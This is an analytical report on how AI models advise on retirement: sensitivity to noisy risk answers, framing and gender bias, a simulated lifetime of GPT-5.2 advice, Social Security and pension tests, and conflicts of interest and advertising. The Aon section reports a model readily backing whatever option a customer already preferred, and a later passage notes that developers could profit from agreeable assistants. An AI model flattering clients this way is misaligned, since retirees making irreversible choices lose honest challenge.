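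t = m + λ(x − m), with λ = (ρ − R²)/(1 − R²)

Here x is the client's stated answer, m is the answer expected from the client's age, income, education and wealth, and t is the resulting estimate of the client's true attitude. The retest reliability is ρ, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that those facts predict. The factor λ sets how much of the difference between x and m to include in the estimate.

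In the American survey, ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so about 47% of the variation in answers was stable and the facts predicted 21%. The facts left 79% unexplained, of which 26 percentage points were stable. That makes λ = 0.26/0.79, or 0.33, so an adviser should start from the answer the facts predict and move a third of the way toward the answer the client gave.

Suppose the four statements are numbered from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk), and people with our client's age, income, education and wealth typically choose 2. If the client also chooses 2, the estimate is 2. If the client chooses 1 on another day, the estimate falls by only about a third of a level, to 2 + 0.33 × (1 − 2) = 1.67.

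For clients aged 60 and over whose answers changed, the models moved the stock share by roughly 25 points per level, or $75,000 of our client's pot. An adviser who shared the models' view of how attitude should affect a portfolio, but used Kelley's estimate, would move it by about 8 points, or $25,000.

If the facts about a client had no predictive value, R² would be zero and λ would equal the retest reliability. An adviser who knows little about a client beyond the risk answer therefore has to rely on it more, and can make the advice more stable only by moving every client towards the same average portfolio.

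### The claim that models overreact

Bakshi and colleagues estimate that the models move their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as the answer's reliability justifies. This calculation depends on how each model would advise a client whose attitude to risk was certain. They approximated that by telling each model in the prompt that answers to the risk question are very reliable and that almost everyone gives the same answer years later.

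The line changed little. Without the line, five models responded to the answer 96% to 100% as strongly as they did with it, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded 89% as strongly, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 responded 77% as strongly. A model that had already been discounting the answer as Kelley's formula prescribes would have responded only 33% as strongly. Dividing 0.77 or 1.00 by 0.33 gives about 2.3 or 3, which is roughly where the published range comes from.

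The estimate depends on five assumptions. An answer must be the person's true attitude plus random noise that is unrelated to the attitude. The noise must also be unrelated to the facts in the profile. A model's advice must rise by the same amount with each step up in the answer. The correlation between the two interviews must measure the answer's reliability. The model's response to the added line must show how its advice would change with an attitude known for certain.

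Some of these assumptions are only approximations. Someone whose true attitude is at the most cautious level can err only upwards, so the noise is not independent of the attitude. The models' advice also flattens out near the top of the 0–10 scale. Treating the four statements as coarse categories on a continuous scale lowered the range to between 2.0 and 2.7. The assumption about the added line is harder to check. The estimate is too high if a model ignores the line and keeps discounting the answer, and too low if it reads the line as an instruction to rely on the answer more than it otherwise would.

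Using the correlation of 0.47 as the answer's reliability treats every change of answer as noise. If some people had really become more or less willing to take risks by 2009, the answers were more reliable than that, and advice should follow them more closely. The next table covers higher reliabilities.

| Reliability | Where the figure comes from | λ | How many times too far the models move |
|---|---|---|---|
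| 0.47 | American households, two years apart | 0.33 | 2.4–3.3 |
| 0.57 | Basel and Berlin, six months apart | 0.46 | 1.8–2.4 |
| 0.68 | Average for stated-risk measures in the Basel and Berlin research | 0.59 | 1.4–1.8 |
| 0.80 | Higher than any single-question retest the researchers know of | 0.75 | 1.1–1.5 |

If the true short-term reliability is between 0.57 and 0.68, noise accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in how people's answers changed between 2007 and 2009, and real changes in attitude account for the rest. In that case, the models overreact by a factor of about two, or somewhat less. If the reliability is 0.80, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would react by about the right amount.

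None of this affects the swing itself, which the researchers observed directly. The factor also doesn't measure whether the advice is good, because it compares each model only with that model's own standard for how attitude should affect a portfolio. If a model wrongly recommended no stocks to every cautious 30-year-old, discounting the answer would reduce the mistake but not remove it.

### When the wording sways the model

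Human preferences depend on framing, and LLMs may have similar biases because they learn from human writing. One classic experiment gives people $1,000 and then a choice between a certain extra $500 and a coin toss for an extra $1,000 or nothing. Most take the certain $500. When people are instead given $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and a coin toss for losing $1,000 or nothing, most take the coin toss. Yet the two choices are identical, since in both the safe option leaves people with $1,500 and the coin toss leaves them with $1,000 or $2,000.

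Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put this and many similar questions to twelve LLMs from four companies. On questions about preferences, bigger and more advanced models tended to answer more like people. Of six preference questions, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. On questions about beliefs, which have a correct statistical answer, bigger and more advanced models tended to answer less like people and more correctly. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro got two out of ten right, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash got five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten.

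The researchers conjecture that models learn human tastes from training on human feedback, while more data and computing power improve their statistical reasoning. Telling a model to act as a rational investor reduced the biases only modestly. The researchers chose the models in 2023 and 2024, so the results may not apply to current ones.

If the pattern holds, an assistant could give a client sound odds of reaching 90, which is a question about beliefs, and still lean towards or away from an annuity depending on whether the client had asked about "investing $100,000" or "income for life". Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, found a gap of that kind between what models estimate and what they choose. Models looked at an image unrelated to the investment and then chose between a safe asset and a risky one. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage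 points but had little effect on the models' stated probability that the risky asset was good, so checking those probabilities would not have revealed the shift in choices.

Simpler changes to a prompt have had smaller effects. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a "Wo"*, changed only the word "man" to "woman" in prompts to 33 LLMs. The recommended share in equity funds fell by 1.8 percentage points on average, and the gap shrank but did not disappear when the prompt gave more information about the investor. Choukhmane and colleagues added labels such as "I am a man" to messages that ordinary people had written. The model's reaction to the label accounted for a third of the gap between the stock shares recommended to men and women, and differences in what men and women wrote accounted for the rest. Race labels left the advice essentially unchanged.

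The 1.8-point effect is far smaller than the 24- to 35-point shifts that followed a change in the risk answer. But it goes in the same direction for every woman who asks, whereas an unstable answer may lead to too many stocks one year and too few the next.

### When sensitivity is a virtue

An adviser who recommended 50% in stocks to everybody would have a swing of zero but would be useless to many clients. Bakshi and colleagues therefore also divide the swing by the standard deviation of a model's advice across clients. This ratio was between 0.43 and 0.52 in the seven models, so asking the same person twice moved the advice by about half a standard deviation.

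Fieberg and colleagues judged similar behaviour more favourably in a 2025 study described by Ross and Lo. They gave 32 LLMs 64 investor profiles and judged the models' response to stated risk tolerance to be broadly appropriate. Such a test checks whether advice changes sensibly between a cautious client and a bold one. A model that overreacts to the risk answer will pass easily, because the client's stated risk tolerance is treated as accurate.

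Bakshi and colleagues report that a 2026 paper by Rumpf and others found human advice, both professional and amateur, to be about a third as sensitive to declared risk tolerance as an LLM's. Responding a third as strongly is about right for the American answers under Kelley's estimate, so people might have learned from experience to discount what clients say.

A less flattering explanation is that human advisers may recommend what they hold themselves, which would keep their swing small without benefiting the client. *Do financial advisors have different beliefs than lay people?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which professionals and members of the public recommended a risky share for invented investors. Both groups took the investor's characteristics into account, broadly as portfolio theory says they should, but their own characteristics and portfolios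 also influenced them. The professionals paid more attention than the amateurs to the investor, but also to their own risk aversion and income. Bakshi and colleagues cite other research showing that human advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles.

Sensitivity is therefore useful when the change bears on the decision. If the client develops cancer, loses a spouse or inherits a house, the advice should change, perhaps by a lot. It should change much less if the client has only ticked a neighbouring box. A changed answer looks the same in both cases, but a follow-up question can help to tell them apart, as it did in a scripted test.

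Kelley's estimate is also limited because it gives the best guess for a large group of people, some of whom ticked the wrong box and some of whom meant their answer. A client who has refused all financial risk for forty years would get the same 1.67 as one who misread the question.

### Lifespan, annuities and drawdown

All of these measurements concern portfolios. No published audit seems to have varied how a client's expected lifespan is worded or stated and then measured what an assistant recommends about an annuity or the pace of drawdown. Advice on spending in retirement may follow the client's answer too closely or hardly at all, and the results for stocks do not show which.

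If an assistant budgeted exactly to the age our client named, its advice would depend heavily on that answer. At a return of 3% above inflation, the $300,000 would provide $22,800 a year to age 82 or $17,200 a year to age 90. The live-to and die-by frames produced a difference of about eight years when people answered in percentages, and a difference that size would change the client's yearly budget by $5,600.

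The little evidence available suggests the opposite fault, that AI advice responds too little to how long people expect to live. In a test of chatbots described in the Star-Telegram, five recommended withdrawing 4% a year when asked how to avoid outliving a nest egg, and two recommended 5%. Choukhmane and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5.2 tended to recommend fixed withdrawal rules in retirement. For our client, 4% is $12,000 in the first year, whether they expect to die at 82 or at 90. An assistant that ignores expected lifespan isn't affected by how the lifespan question is worded, but it also doesn't adjust its advice for a serious illness.

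Unlike an answer about attitude to risk, an answer about lifespan can eventually be checked against the outcome. The Japanese study found 0.12 extra years of survival for each extra year of expected life, and that figure can serve as the weight on the client's answer, as λ does in Kelley's formula. If the mortality tables give our client an expected age at death of 84 and the client says 94, the estimate rises to about 85. If a change in wording had led the client to say 86 instead, the estimate would be a little over 84.

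The figure of 0.12 already accounts for health. An assistant that knows nothing about the client's health should give the answer more weight, because it partly reflects how well the client feels.

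## How good AI retirement advice is

Stable advice can still be bad. Suppose an assistant recommends the 4% rule to our client, which means withdrawing $12,000 in the first year, and adds that many planners use it. The reply is factually accurate, but a life-cycle model would probably have a client without heirs spend more. How well the advice fits also depends on the person, since $12,000 may suit someone who hopes to leave money to a daughter but be needlessly small for someone with a serious illness. Whether the client ends up better off also depends on what they would have done otherwise, such as spending all their savings in five years or paying an adviser for a plan.

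AI advice compares well with what most people do on their own. It is much less reliable for exact figures, and researchers have hardly tested it on annuities.

### A simulated lifetime of advice

Choukhmane and colleagues compared AI advice with a life-cycle model and with people's own behaviour. They collected messages from 1,000 adults and kept 952, excluding people who failed a check for AI-written answers or strayed from the topic. They then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65, die by 90 and follow GPT-5.2's advice every year.

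Each simulated year has five steps. The program starts with the person's circumstances, in the paper's example those of the 26-year-old earning $68,810. It then picks a random respondent of similar age, income and employment, and puts the simulated person's figures into that respondent's messages. In the example, it picked the 25-year-old who wanted to go out more, and changed their $80,000 in savings to $24,380. Third, GPT-5.2 replies in at most 200 words. Fourth, a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, turns the reply into amounts to spend and to put into each of four assets: bonds and cash, diversified stock funds, individual stocks, and other risky holdings such as crypto and gold. Finally, the program draws the year's random outcomes. The 26-year-old's pay rose to $73,016, bonds returned 2% and stocks about 3%, so the person turned 27 with $43,310. The next year uses another respondent's messages,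 and GPT-5.2 has no memory of its earlier advice.

There is less evidence for people of our client's age. All the advice for ages 65 to 89 is based on messages from 132 retired respondents, hardly any of whom were over 80.

### Closer to the textbook than people are

A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and the average respondent held about 30% of their savings in stocks. In every age group, more than a fifth had less than $10,000. By contrast, nearly everyone who followed GPT-5.2's advice throughout their working life would own stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and would have more than $10,000 by age 30.

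The next table gives averages for simulated people in work. The life-cycle model faces the same luck but chooses spending and investments by calculation.

| Age | Share in stocks, AI advice | Share in stocks, life-cycle model | Savings, AI advice | Savings, life-cycle model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–29 | 45% | 86% | $47,000 | $70,000 |
| 30–39 | 69% | 97% | $216,000 | $335,000 |
| 40–49 | 73% | 82% | $618,000 | $736,000 |
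| 50–59 | 66% | 67% | $1,350,000 | $1,124,000 |
| 60–64 | 59% | 57% | $2,148,000 | $1,316,000 |

For young people, the AI advice is more cautious than the model's, partly because it puts building an emergency fund first. From age 50, the share it recommends holding in stocks is close to the model's and falls with age, as it should in theory. The advice also adjusts sensibly to people's concerns. When people mentioned inflation or a possible recession, GPT-5.2 recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of income and holding 2 points less in stocks. When they mentioned financial hardship, it recommended saving about 10 points less of income.

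Most of the improvement comes from following the AI's advice for decades. Applying the advice only once, to respondents' real finances, raised stock ownership by 5 to 10 points and the average stock share by about 5 points. Our client has no working years left to build savings, so these smaller figures are a better guide to what one conversation could do.

The preference for diversified funds may also depend on the request. Researchers at Rice, Michigan State and Berkeley asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to manage hypothetical household investments. All four recommended a few holdings, mainly large technology companies heavily covered in the media, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026). Choukhmane's respondents had asked how to divide savings between stocks and safer options, which calls for an answer about broad categories.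 Chatbots are probably more likely to list companies when asked to run a portfolio.

### Saving too much and spending too little

GPT-5.2's advice departs furthest from theory on spending. Leaving out an adjustment for household size, the person in the life-cycle model chooses yearly spending, c, to maximize

E Σ β^t × S(t) × c(t)^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here S(t) is the chance of being alive in year t, γ measures how much the person dislikes risk, and β is the weight on satisfaction one year later. An impatient person has a β below 1. Choukhmane and colleagues tried about 24,000 combinations of β and γ to find the one that best reproduced the savings and stock shares of people who follow the advice. The best γ was 5.3, which is ordinary, but the best β was 1.034. Only someone who cared more about next year's satisfaction than this year's would choose to save so much. The best β was similar for Gemini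 3 Flash (1.054) and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra (1.032).

The researchers suggest that a high savings target might be useful if people usually save less than advised. That argument is weaker in retirement, when many people already underspend and a cautious adviser pushes them to spend even less.

More than 98% of GPT-5.2's recommended withdrawals in retirement were 4% of assets or less, while the life-cycle model's withdrawals were almost never below 4%. The 4% rule became popular after a 1998 article by Cooley, Hubbard and Walz, and human advisers often use it too. The usual rule raises the first year's amount with inflation, but the simulation applied the percentage to whatever was left each year. If our client withdrew 4% of the remaining balance each year and earned a steady 3% above inflation, the withdrawals would shrink from $12,000 at 65 to about $9,200 at 89, and the client would still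 have about $226,000 at 90. Spending the savings evenly until 90 would have allowed $17,200 a year.

Real returns vary, and the 4% rule exists to protect people from bad markets early in retirement. The life-cycle model also favors faster spending because it assumes that everyone dies by 90 and nobody wants to leave an inheritance, whereas many real retirees live longer. So 4% is closer to sensible than the simulation implies. Giving nearly everyone the same rate is harder to defend.

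GPT-5.2 made a related mistake in its advice on job loss. When simulated income fell by about half, it recommended cutting spending by about as much, even to people with large savings. In the life-cycle model, people with large savings drew on them and barely cut their spending.

The advice also rarely included rebalancing, which means selling what has grown and buying what has not to restore the intended mix. If our client holds half of the $300,000 in stocks, and stocks rise by 30% while bonds stay flat, the stock share rises to 57%, leaving the client more exposed to a crash. In the simulation, stock shares changed almost one-for-one with this kind of drift, about twice the rate found in a study of real households.

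Both faults could have arisen when GPT-5 mini converted the replies into dollar amounts. It was told to set spending equal to income when a reply gave no amounts, and to move existing money only when the reply called for it. The researchers therefore ran a version in which GPT-5.2 saw all of the person's finances and gave the amounts itself. The drift and the response to job loss barely changed, and the share of withdrawals at or below 4% fell only to 92%.

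A better prompt helped with some of these problems. The researchers wrote a structured prompt that listed the person's income and balances, stated assumptions about returns, and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser in the client's best interest. With this prompt, β fell to 0.99, fewer withdrawals were at or below 4%, and spending fell less after a job loss. Rebalancing did not improve, even though the prompt asked directly whether to move money between accounts. Few people write such prompts, and in Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Choukhmane says the real challenge is to make the advice work for people who don't.

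### A lifetime without annuities

None of the four assets in the simulation is an annuity. If GPT-5.2 had recommended one, GPT-5 mini, following its instructions, would have classified the purchase as "other", along with crypto and gold, and the simulation would have given it returns as volatile as a single company's stock.

Leaving out annuities matters most in the structured prompt, which describes a single client who does not care about wealth after death. Under Yaari's result, such a client should annuitize everything, but GPT-5.2 has to divide the money among four accounts, none of which is an annuity. The life-cycle model also leaves out annuities, so it calculates the best plan for someone who must bear all their longevity risk alone.

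The study therefore can't show whether GPT-5.2 recommends annuities to the people who would gain from them. It also measures withdrawals against a plan that an annuity could improve on. At the insurer's price of $100,000 for $7,000 a year, our client's whole pot would buy $21,000 a year for life, compared with $12,000 from a 4% withdrawal. Inflation would erode the annuity income, but the loss from slow drawdown could still be larger than the simulation suggests for a client with no heirs, and smaller for a client who wants to leave money behind.

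Adding annuities would require a fifth asset as well as new messages, because the researchers asked people to write about investing in stocks and safer options. They note that their method could also cover insurance.

### What users leave out and what the model puts in

GPT-5.2 often raised topics that users had not. Choukhmane and colleagues used keywords to track 27 topics and found that 84% of replies mentioned liquidity, or quick access to money, compared with 6% of users' messages. High-yield savings accounts appeared in 59% of replies and 3.5% of messages, and US Treasury securities in 40% of replies and 1% of messages. The model mentioned Vanguard products in 7% of replies and cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin in 1.9%.

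Much of this is useful. People who ask how to invest may not have thought about an emergency fund, and a good adviser would bring it up. But an annuity is one of the least liquid things a retiree can buy, so a model that routinely stresses accessible money may steer our client away from annuities without ever discussing them.

Users' messages also affected the result. The researchers reran the simulation with only one group's messages at a time, keeping every simulated person's luck the same.

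| Whose messages | Average savings at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 lower (4.1%) | 2.9 points less in stocks |
| People with at least one wrong answer on a five-question financial literacy test, compared with the rest | $46,000 lower (4.1%) | 1.6 points less in stocks |
| People who had not recently used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 lower (5.7%) | Total savings 4.3% lower |

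The model did not receive anyone's test score or history with AI, so the last two gaps can only come from what people wrote. The experiment with added labels showed that the gender gap also depends on how the model responds to a person's stated gender. In a single year, messages written by women lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by 0.96 percentage points, and the label "woman" lowered it by another 0.54 points.

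Part of the gap may reflect different goals rather than worse questions, because the program adjusts income and savings but not people's goals. One respondent with no AI experience asked where to invest "starting with $50", while an experienced user had $5,000 to invest and told the model to assume 20 years' professional expertise. The effect of the gender label is harder to justify. Women live longer on average, so their savings need to last longer, yet the label reduced their exposure to the asset with the highest expected return.

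### When to claim Social Security

Americans can start their Social Security retirement benefit at any age from 62 to 70, and the monthly payment at 70 is 76% higher, after inflation, than at 62. Someone who waits is in effect buying an inflation-protected annuity from the government. Tests of advice on when to claim Social Security are therefore the closest thing to tests of annuity advice.

In *Beware of AI's Social Security "Advice"*, the Boston University economist Kotlikoff tested Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on invented households, but did not name the versions. One client was born in January 1964 and had retired on turning 62, which suggests that the test dates from 2026. Kotlikoff compared the answers with those from software his own company sells. All the amounts in the table are present values of future benefits.

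| Question | Kotlikoff's software | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Allen's benefits if he claims at 62 and lives to 100 | $532,000 | Gemini: $485,000 |
| Allen's benefits if he lives only to 80 | $324,000, whether he claims at 62 or 70 | Gemini: $318,000 at 62, $232,000 at 70 |
| Gain to Jane, who has already claimed, from four more years' work at $150,000 | $168,000 | ChatGPT: $20,000–35,000; Perplexity: $114,000; Claude: $184,000 |
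| Gain to a couple with a disabled adult child from the best claiming plan | $124,000 | Claude: $90,000; Perplexity: $264,000 |

The assistants were better at recommending what to do than at estimating how much it was worth. Gemini correctly advised Allen, who was planning to age 100, to wait until 70 to claim. Claude and Perplexity correctly advised the father of the disabled child to claim at once, because his wife and child could not receive benefits on his record until he did. That rule is fairly obscure, and following general advice to wait until 70 would have cost the family a lot of money.

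Jane's case was harder. Social Security withholds benefits from people who claim early and then earn above a limit, but raises their later payments to make up for it. ChatGPT mentioned neither rule. Claude and Perplexity mentioned both, but not that Jane could suspend her benefit at 67 and restart it at 70 with payments 24% higher. Getting an answer of $35,000 instead of $168,000 could easily change whether someone takes a job.

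Kotlikoff has a commercial reason to find fault, and the test has flaws. The question gave Jane's age as 63, which does not fit her birth date. Kotlikoff also faults Gemini for putting Allen's benefits from waiting at $1.3 million instead of $663,000, but Gemini labelled its figure as the total of future payments, not their value today. Even if the software is wrong, the assistants gave different answers to the same question, and Claude's and Perplexity's estimates of the couple's gain could not both have been close.

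Kotlikoff also noticed that the assistants' explanations kept returning to the break-even age, at which someone who waits has collected as much in total as someone who claimed early. This is the investment frame again, which makes the benefit look like a bet on living long.

### Real pension cases

Aon, a consultancy that advises pension schemes, tested AI on actual British retirement decisions in early 2026. It used GPT-5.1 on a secure internal platform (Marchant, 2026, *Aon research points to 'mixed' results on AI investment advice*). Staff took the role of real scheme members, using the members' retirement packs and the planning tools that schemes provide. They compared the AI's output with recordings of what human advisers had told the same members and with the advisers' written recommendations (Stapleton, *AI will become 'significant part' of how members navigate retirement, Aon says*).

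Aon found that the AI's explanations were often clear, but it gave different recommendations from the same information, made some calculation errors, and sometimes presented speculation as fact. mallowstreet's *Pension firms find AI useful* reports that the AI needed very little prompting to support the option a customer already preferred, while human advisers challenged customers much more. This may be Aon's most serious finding for irreversible decisions, because people near retirement have often made up their minds before they ask anyone. Aon sells services to the schemes that employ human advisers, and the press reports do not state how often each problem occurred.

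Choukhmane and colleagues measured the inconsistency by sending each respondent's messages through the whole process five times. For the typical respondent, the standard deviation was $3,220 for recommended spending for the year and 6.5 percentage points for the recommended stock share. Converting the same reply five times produced much less variation, so most of the variation came from GPT-5.2 writing different advice. Bakshi and colleagues found far smaller differences when they sent complete profiles twice, although changing an answer about risk still had a large effect on their models' advice. Advice seems to depend more on chance when clients give less information.

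Broader tests mostly check facts. The British consumer group Which? asked several chatbots 15 of the most common online money questions, including some on retirement, according to its *Can AI replace financial advice?* ChatGPT directed people looking for lost pensions to a service that no longer exists, according to Which?'s *Make money make sense*, and Microsoft's Copilot quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. An assistant that searches an official website before answering could avoid errors like these, but it could less easily avoid Aon's calculation errors or the habit of agreeing with the customer.

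Overall scores are less informative. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that major models failed 57% of the questions in one study, but that figure depends on how hard the questions were. Journalists at Money gave ChatGPT a B- and Gemini a B+ on topics that included retirement, but some of the graders were two full letter grades apart on the same answer, so they were probably using different standards.

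Tests of drawdown advice are rarer still. In the newspaper test that asked chatbots how to avoid outliving retirement savings, the 4% and 5% answers were in line with GPT-5.2's usual answers. No published test seems to have scored an assistant's recommendations on whether to buy an annuity, how much of the savings to use or which type to choose.

### Compared with human advisers

Human advice is an uneven benchmark for AI advice. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research showing that human advisers are often expensive, can give poor advice, and sometimes have conflicts of interest or engage in misconduct.

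In a *Journal of Corporate Finance* study, summarised in King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), 190 professional advisers and nine LLMs each chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the LLMs chose safer portfolios than the advisers did and took less account of differences between clients. The advisers projected their own preferences onto clients. Over 20 years, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £230,700 under the average human recommendation and £189,100 under the most cautious LLM. That gap is about one percentage point of return a year, roughly what an adviser charges. After a 1% annual fee, the human figure fell to £190,300.

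The most cautious LLM was the extreme case. Some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers did, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisers' overall pattern of choices. The calculation also credits the adviser only for choosing the portfolio. An adviser who stopped our client from cashing in the whole pot, or who talked them through an annuity they needed, might be worth several times the fee.

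This study found most LLMs too cautious, while the simulation found that AI advice would greatly increase people's stock holdings. The results are compatible because they use different benchmarks. AI may recommend fewer stocks than a wealthy client's adviser would, but still many more than ordinary people hold.

Most people would not consult a professional if they didn't use an AI assistant. Only 8.6% of British adults received regulated financial advice in 2024, according to FCA figures that Stapleton quotes. De Silva, one of Choukhmane's co-authors, argues in Blumberg's *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (2026) that AI is better than asking friends and family or doing a simple internet search, which is how many people decide now. The simulation supports this for saving and investing during working life, but it provides much less evidence about retirement, where cautious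 spending advice may only reinforce what people already do.

People tend to follow advice only partly, which limits how much even good advice can help them. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean workers with defined contribution pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw one of two AI recommendations and could revise their choice. In spring 2024, GPT-4 Turbo had produced an aggressive portfolio and GPT-4o a conservative one from the same product information. About 81% of participants revised their choice, and those who did typically moved about halfway towards the advice. Overall, participants' final portfolios reflected 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

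The two models led workers to take different amounts of risk, but there was no detectable difference in expected return per unit of risk. The models were old, and the participants were 35 to 55, so they had years to correct a mistake. Our client could also move halfway towards an assistant's advice, by annuitizing $75,000 when it suggested $150,000, but could not later undo the purchase.

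## Conflicts of interest and steering towards products

A conflict of interest exists when an adviser, or the company behind one, stands to gain from a choice that may not be best for the client. The conflict comes from the adviser's position, so it exists even when the advice is good. GPT-5.2 recommends slow withdrawals to almost every retiree, but OpenAI has no obvious reason to want retirees to spend slowly. The advice would be more troubling if OpenAI earned a fee on the money retirees left invested.

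Suppose an AI assistant recommends one insurer's annuity to a client although a rival's would pay $300 a year more for the same price. The assistant may have misread a table of rates. It may have an unintended bias towards the insurer that appeared most often in its training data. Or its operator may have a conflict of interest because the insurer pays it a commission on each sale. The client loses $300 a year in every case. Over many clients, though, random errors favour no particular firm, the unintended bias favours well-known firms, and a conflict of interest favours whichever firm pays.

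According to *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), a developer whose revenue depends on users' attention has a conflict of interest whenever holding that attention does not serve the user. Such a developer could profit from an assistant that tells clients what they want to hear, even if the assistant carries no advertising and earns no commission.

### Why annuities invite conflicts

Insurers usually pay the agent who sells an annuity a share of its price, and they tend to pay more for complicated contracts than for a plain income for life. If the plain one paid 2% and the complicated one 6%, a $100,000 sale to our client would earn the agent either $2,000 or $6,000. An adviser who charges 1% a year on the money they manage has a reason to discourage the purchase, because it would reduce their fees by $1,000 a year.

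Either kind of bias is hard for clients to notice. Some annuities tie the return to a stock index, cap the gains and charge for early withdrawal, which makes them hard to compare with other products. Since few people buy a second annuity, a seller loses little repeat business by selling a poor one. Antoinette Schoar, a finance professor at MIT, said in testimony to Congress that when many clients know little about finance, honest advisers may struggle to compete with those who exaggerate.

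### What human advisers did

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) tested how advisers behave when their own income is involved. They sent trained auditors to meet advisers while posing as clients. The advisers worked in the Boston area, according to Washington Monthly's *Think Twice About That Financial Advisor* (2012). Some auditors claimed to have been chasing returns, or moving money into whatever has risen lately, which generates business for advisers. Others claimed to hold a lot of their employer's stock or very cheap index funds, neither of which earns an adviser much.

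The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced those that were profitable for the advisers. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when a client already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. Incompetence alone would not explain why the advice favoured higher fees, but sincere belief might, since an adviser who thought active funds did better would have looked the same to an auditor as one who recommended them for the fees.

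The behavioural design organisation ideas42 worked on the audit. Its *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018) estimates that conflicted advice costs Americans $17 billion a year and lowers an individual's returns by about one percentage point. On our client's $300,000, that would be about $3,000 a year.

### A lean towards familiar names

LLMs also favour some products over others, usually without anyone paying for it. For *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 16,200 requests for stocks, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies, savings accounts or a mixed portfolio. The requests combined details such as the budget, the investment term and the investor's risk tolerance, but left out age and occupation. They sent each request five times to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and allowed the models to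 reply only with product names or codes and, where relevant, amounts.

They measured concentration with the Gini index, which economists more often use for income inequality:

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ)

Here n is the number of different products a model named, and xᵢ is how often it recommended product i, or how much money it put there, with products ordered from least to most favoured. The index is 0 if every product gets the same and approaches 1 if one product among many gets everything. The index averaged about 0.93 by amount and 0.92 by frequency.

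Stock recommendations were the most concentrated. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus put 32% of its stock allocation into Apple, and GPT-4o named Microsoft in about 83% of its stock recommendations. Microsoft was among the top three stocks by amount for all seven models. The researchers attribute this concentration to training text that over-represents famous companies. Four changes to the prompt, such as telling the model to be a fair recommender, lowered the concentration index by only 0.02 on average.

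A high index does not prove bad advice. A fund that held every company in proportion to its size would also score high, because a few very large companies make up much of the market. The index also rises when a model adds obscure products named only once, even though they make its list more varied. The individual shares are better evidence, since Apple was well under a tenth of the American stock market at the time. For funds, the models favoured Vanguard, which is known for low fees, so this could leave a client better off than the Boston advisers would have.

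Nobody appears to have repeated the whole test on late-2026 models, but later studies point the same way. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave models balanced arguments about investments. Most models preferred large companies and often kept their first judgement when shown evidence against it. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) cites research in which the order of two options affected which one a model chose. The four assistants that ThinkAdvisor described in 2026 also favoured large technology companies.

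Assistants steer people towards products less when asked ordinary questions. Choukhmane and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of people named a specific fund or stock by its code, and GPT-5.2 seldom named a provider such as Vanguard in reply. No comparable figures exist for insurers. An assistant might well name the best-known companies when a client asks where to buy an annuity, and those companies may not offer the highest income.

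### How the companies behind assistants make money

OpenAI began showing advertisements on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans in February 2026, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Gets More Free Features as OpenAI Starts Showing Ads* (2026). In August it extended them to 31 European markets. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbots' shopping advice, notes that the ads are most likely to appear when people ask for product recommendations. Swissinfo reports that OpenAI has promised to label ads, keep them separate from answers and not let them affect what the answers say, though OpenAI does use people's conversations to choose which ads to show.

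In June, OpenAI extended the account-linking feature it had previewed in May to a second paid plan, Plus. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the feature covers more than 12,000 financial institutions. It also describes a planned partnership with Intuit, a maker of tax and finance software, that would let users get a credit card recommendation, see their odds of approval and apply, all inside ChatGPT. The announcement does not mention whether OpenAI would earn anything from the application. It says ChatGPT is "not a replacement for professional financial advice".

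Accounts linked to ChatGPT remain read-only, but OpenAI's agents can now make purchases for the user through a Wallet feature launched in November (Bonk, 2026, *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*).

Anthropic has taken a different position on advertising. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that people reveal more to an assistant than to a search engine, which makes these conversations easier to influence. Anthropic promised that Claude would carry no sponsored links and that advertisers would not influence its answers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Assistant Claude Will Remain Ad-Free*. The promise also rules out product placements that users "did not ask for".

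Anthropic launched its own account-linking feature for paying American subscribers on 5 November 2026. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* that Claude can read bank and card transactions but cannot move or invest money. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026), it also cannot see investment holdings, so our client would still have to type in the size of the pot.

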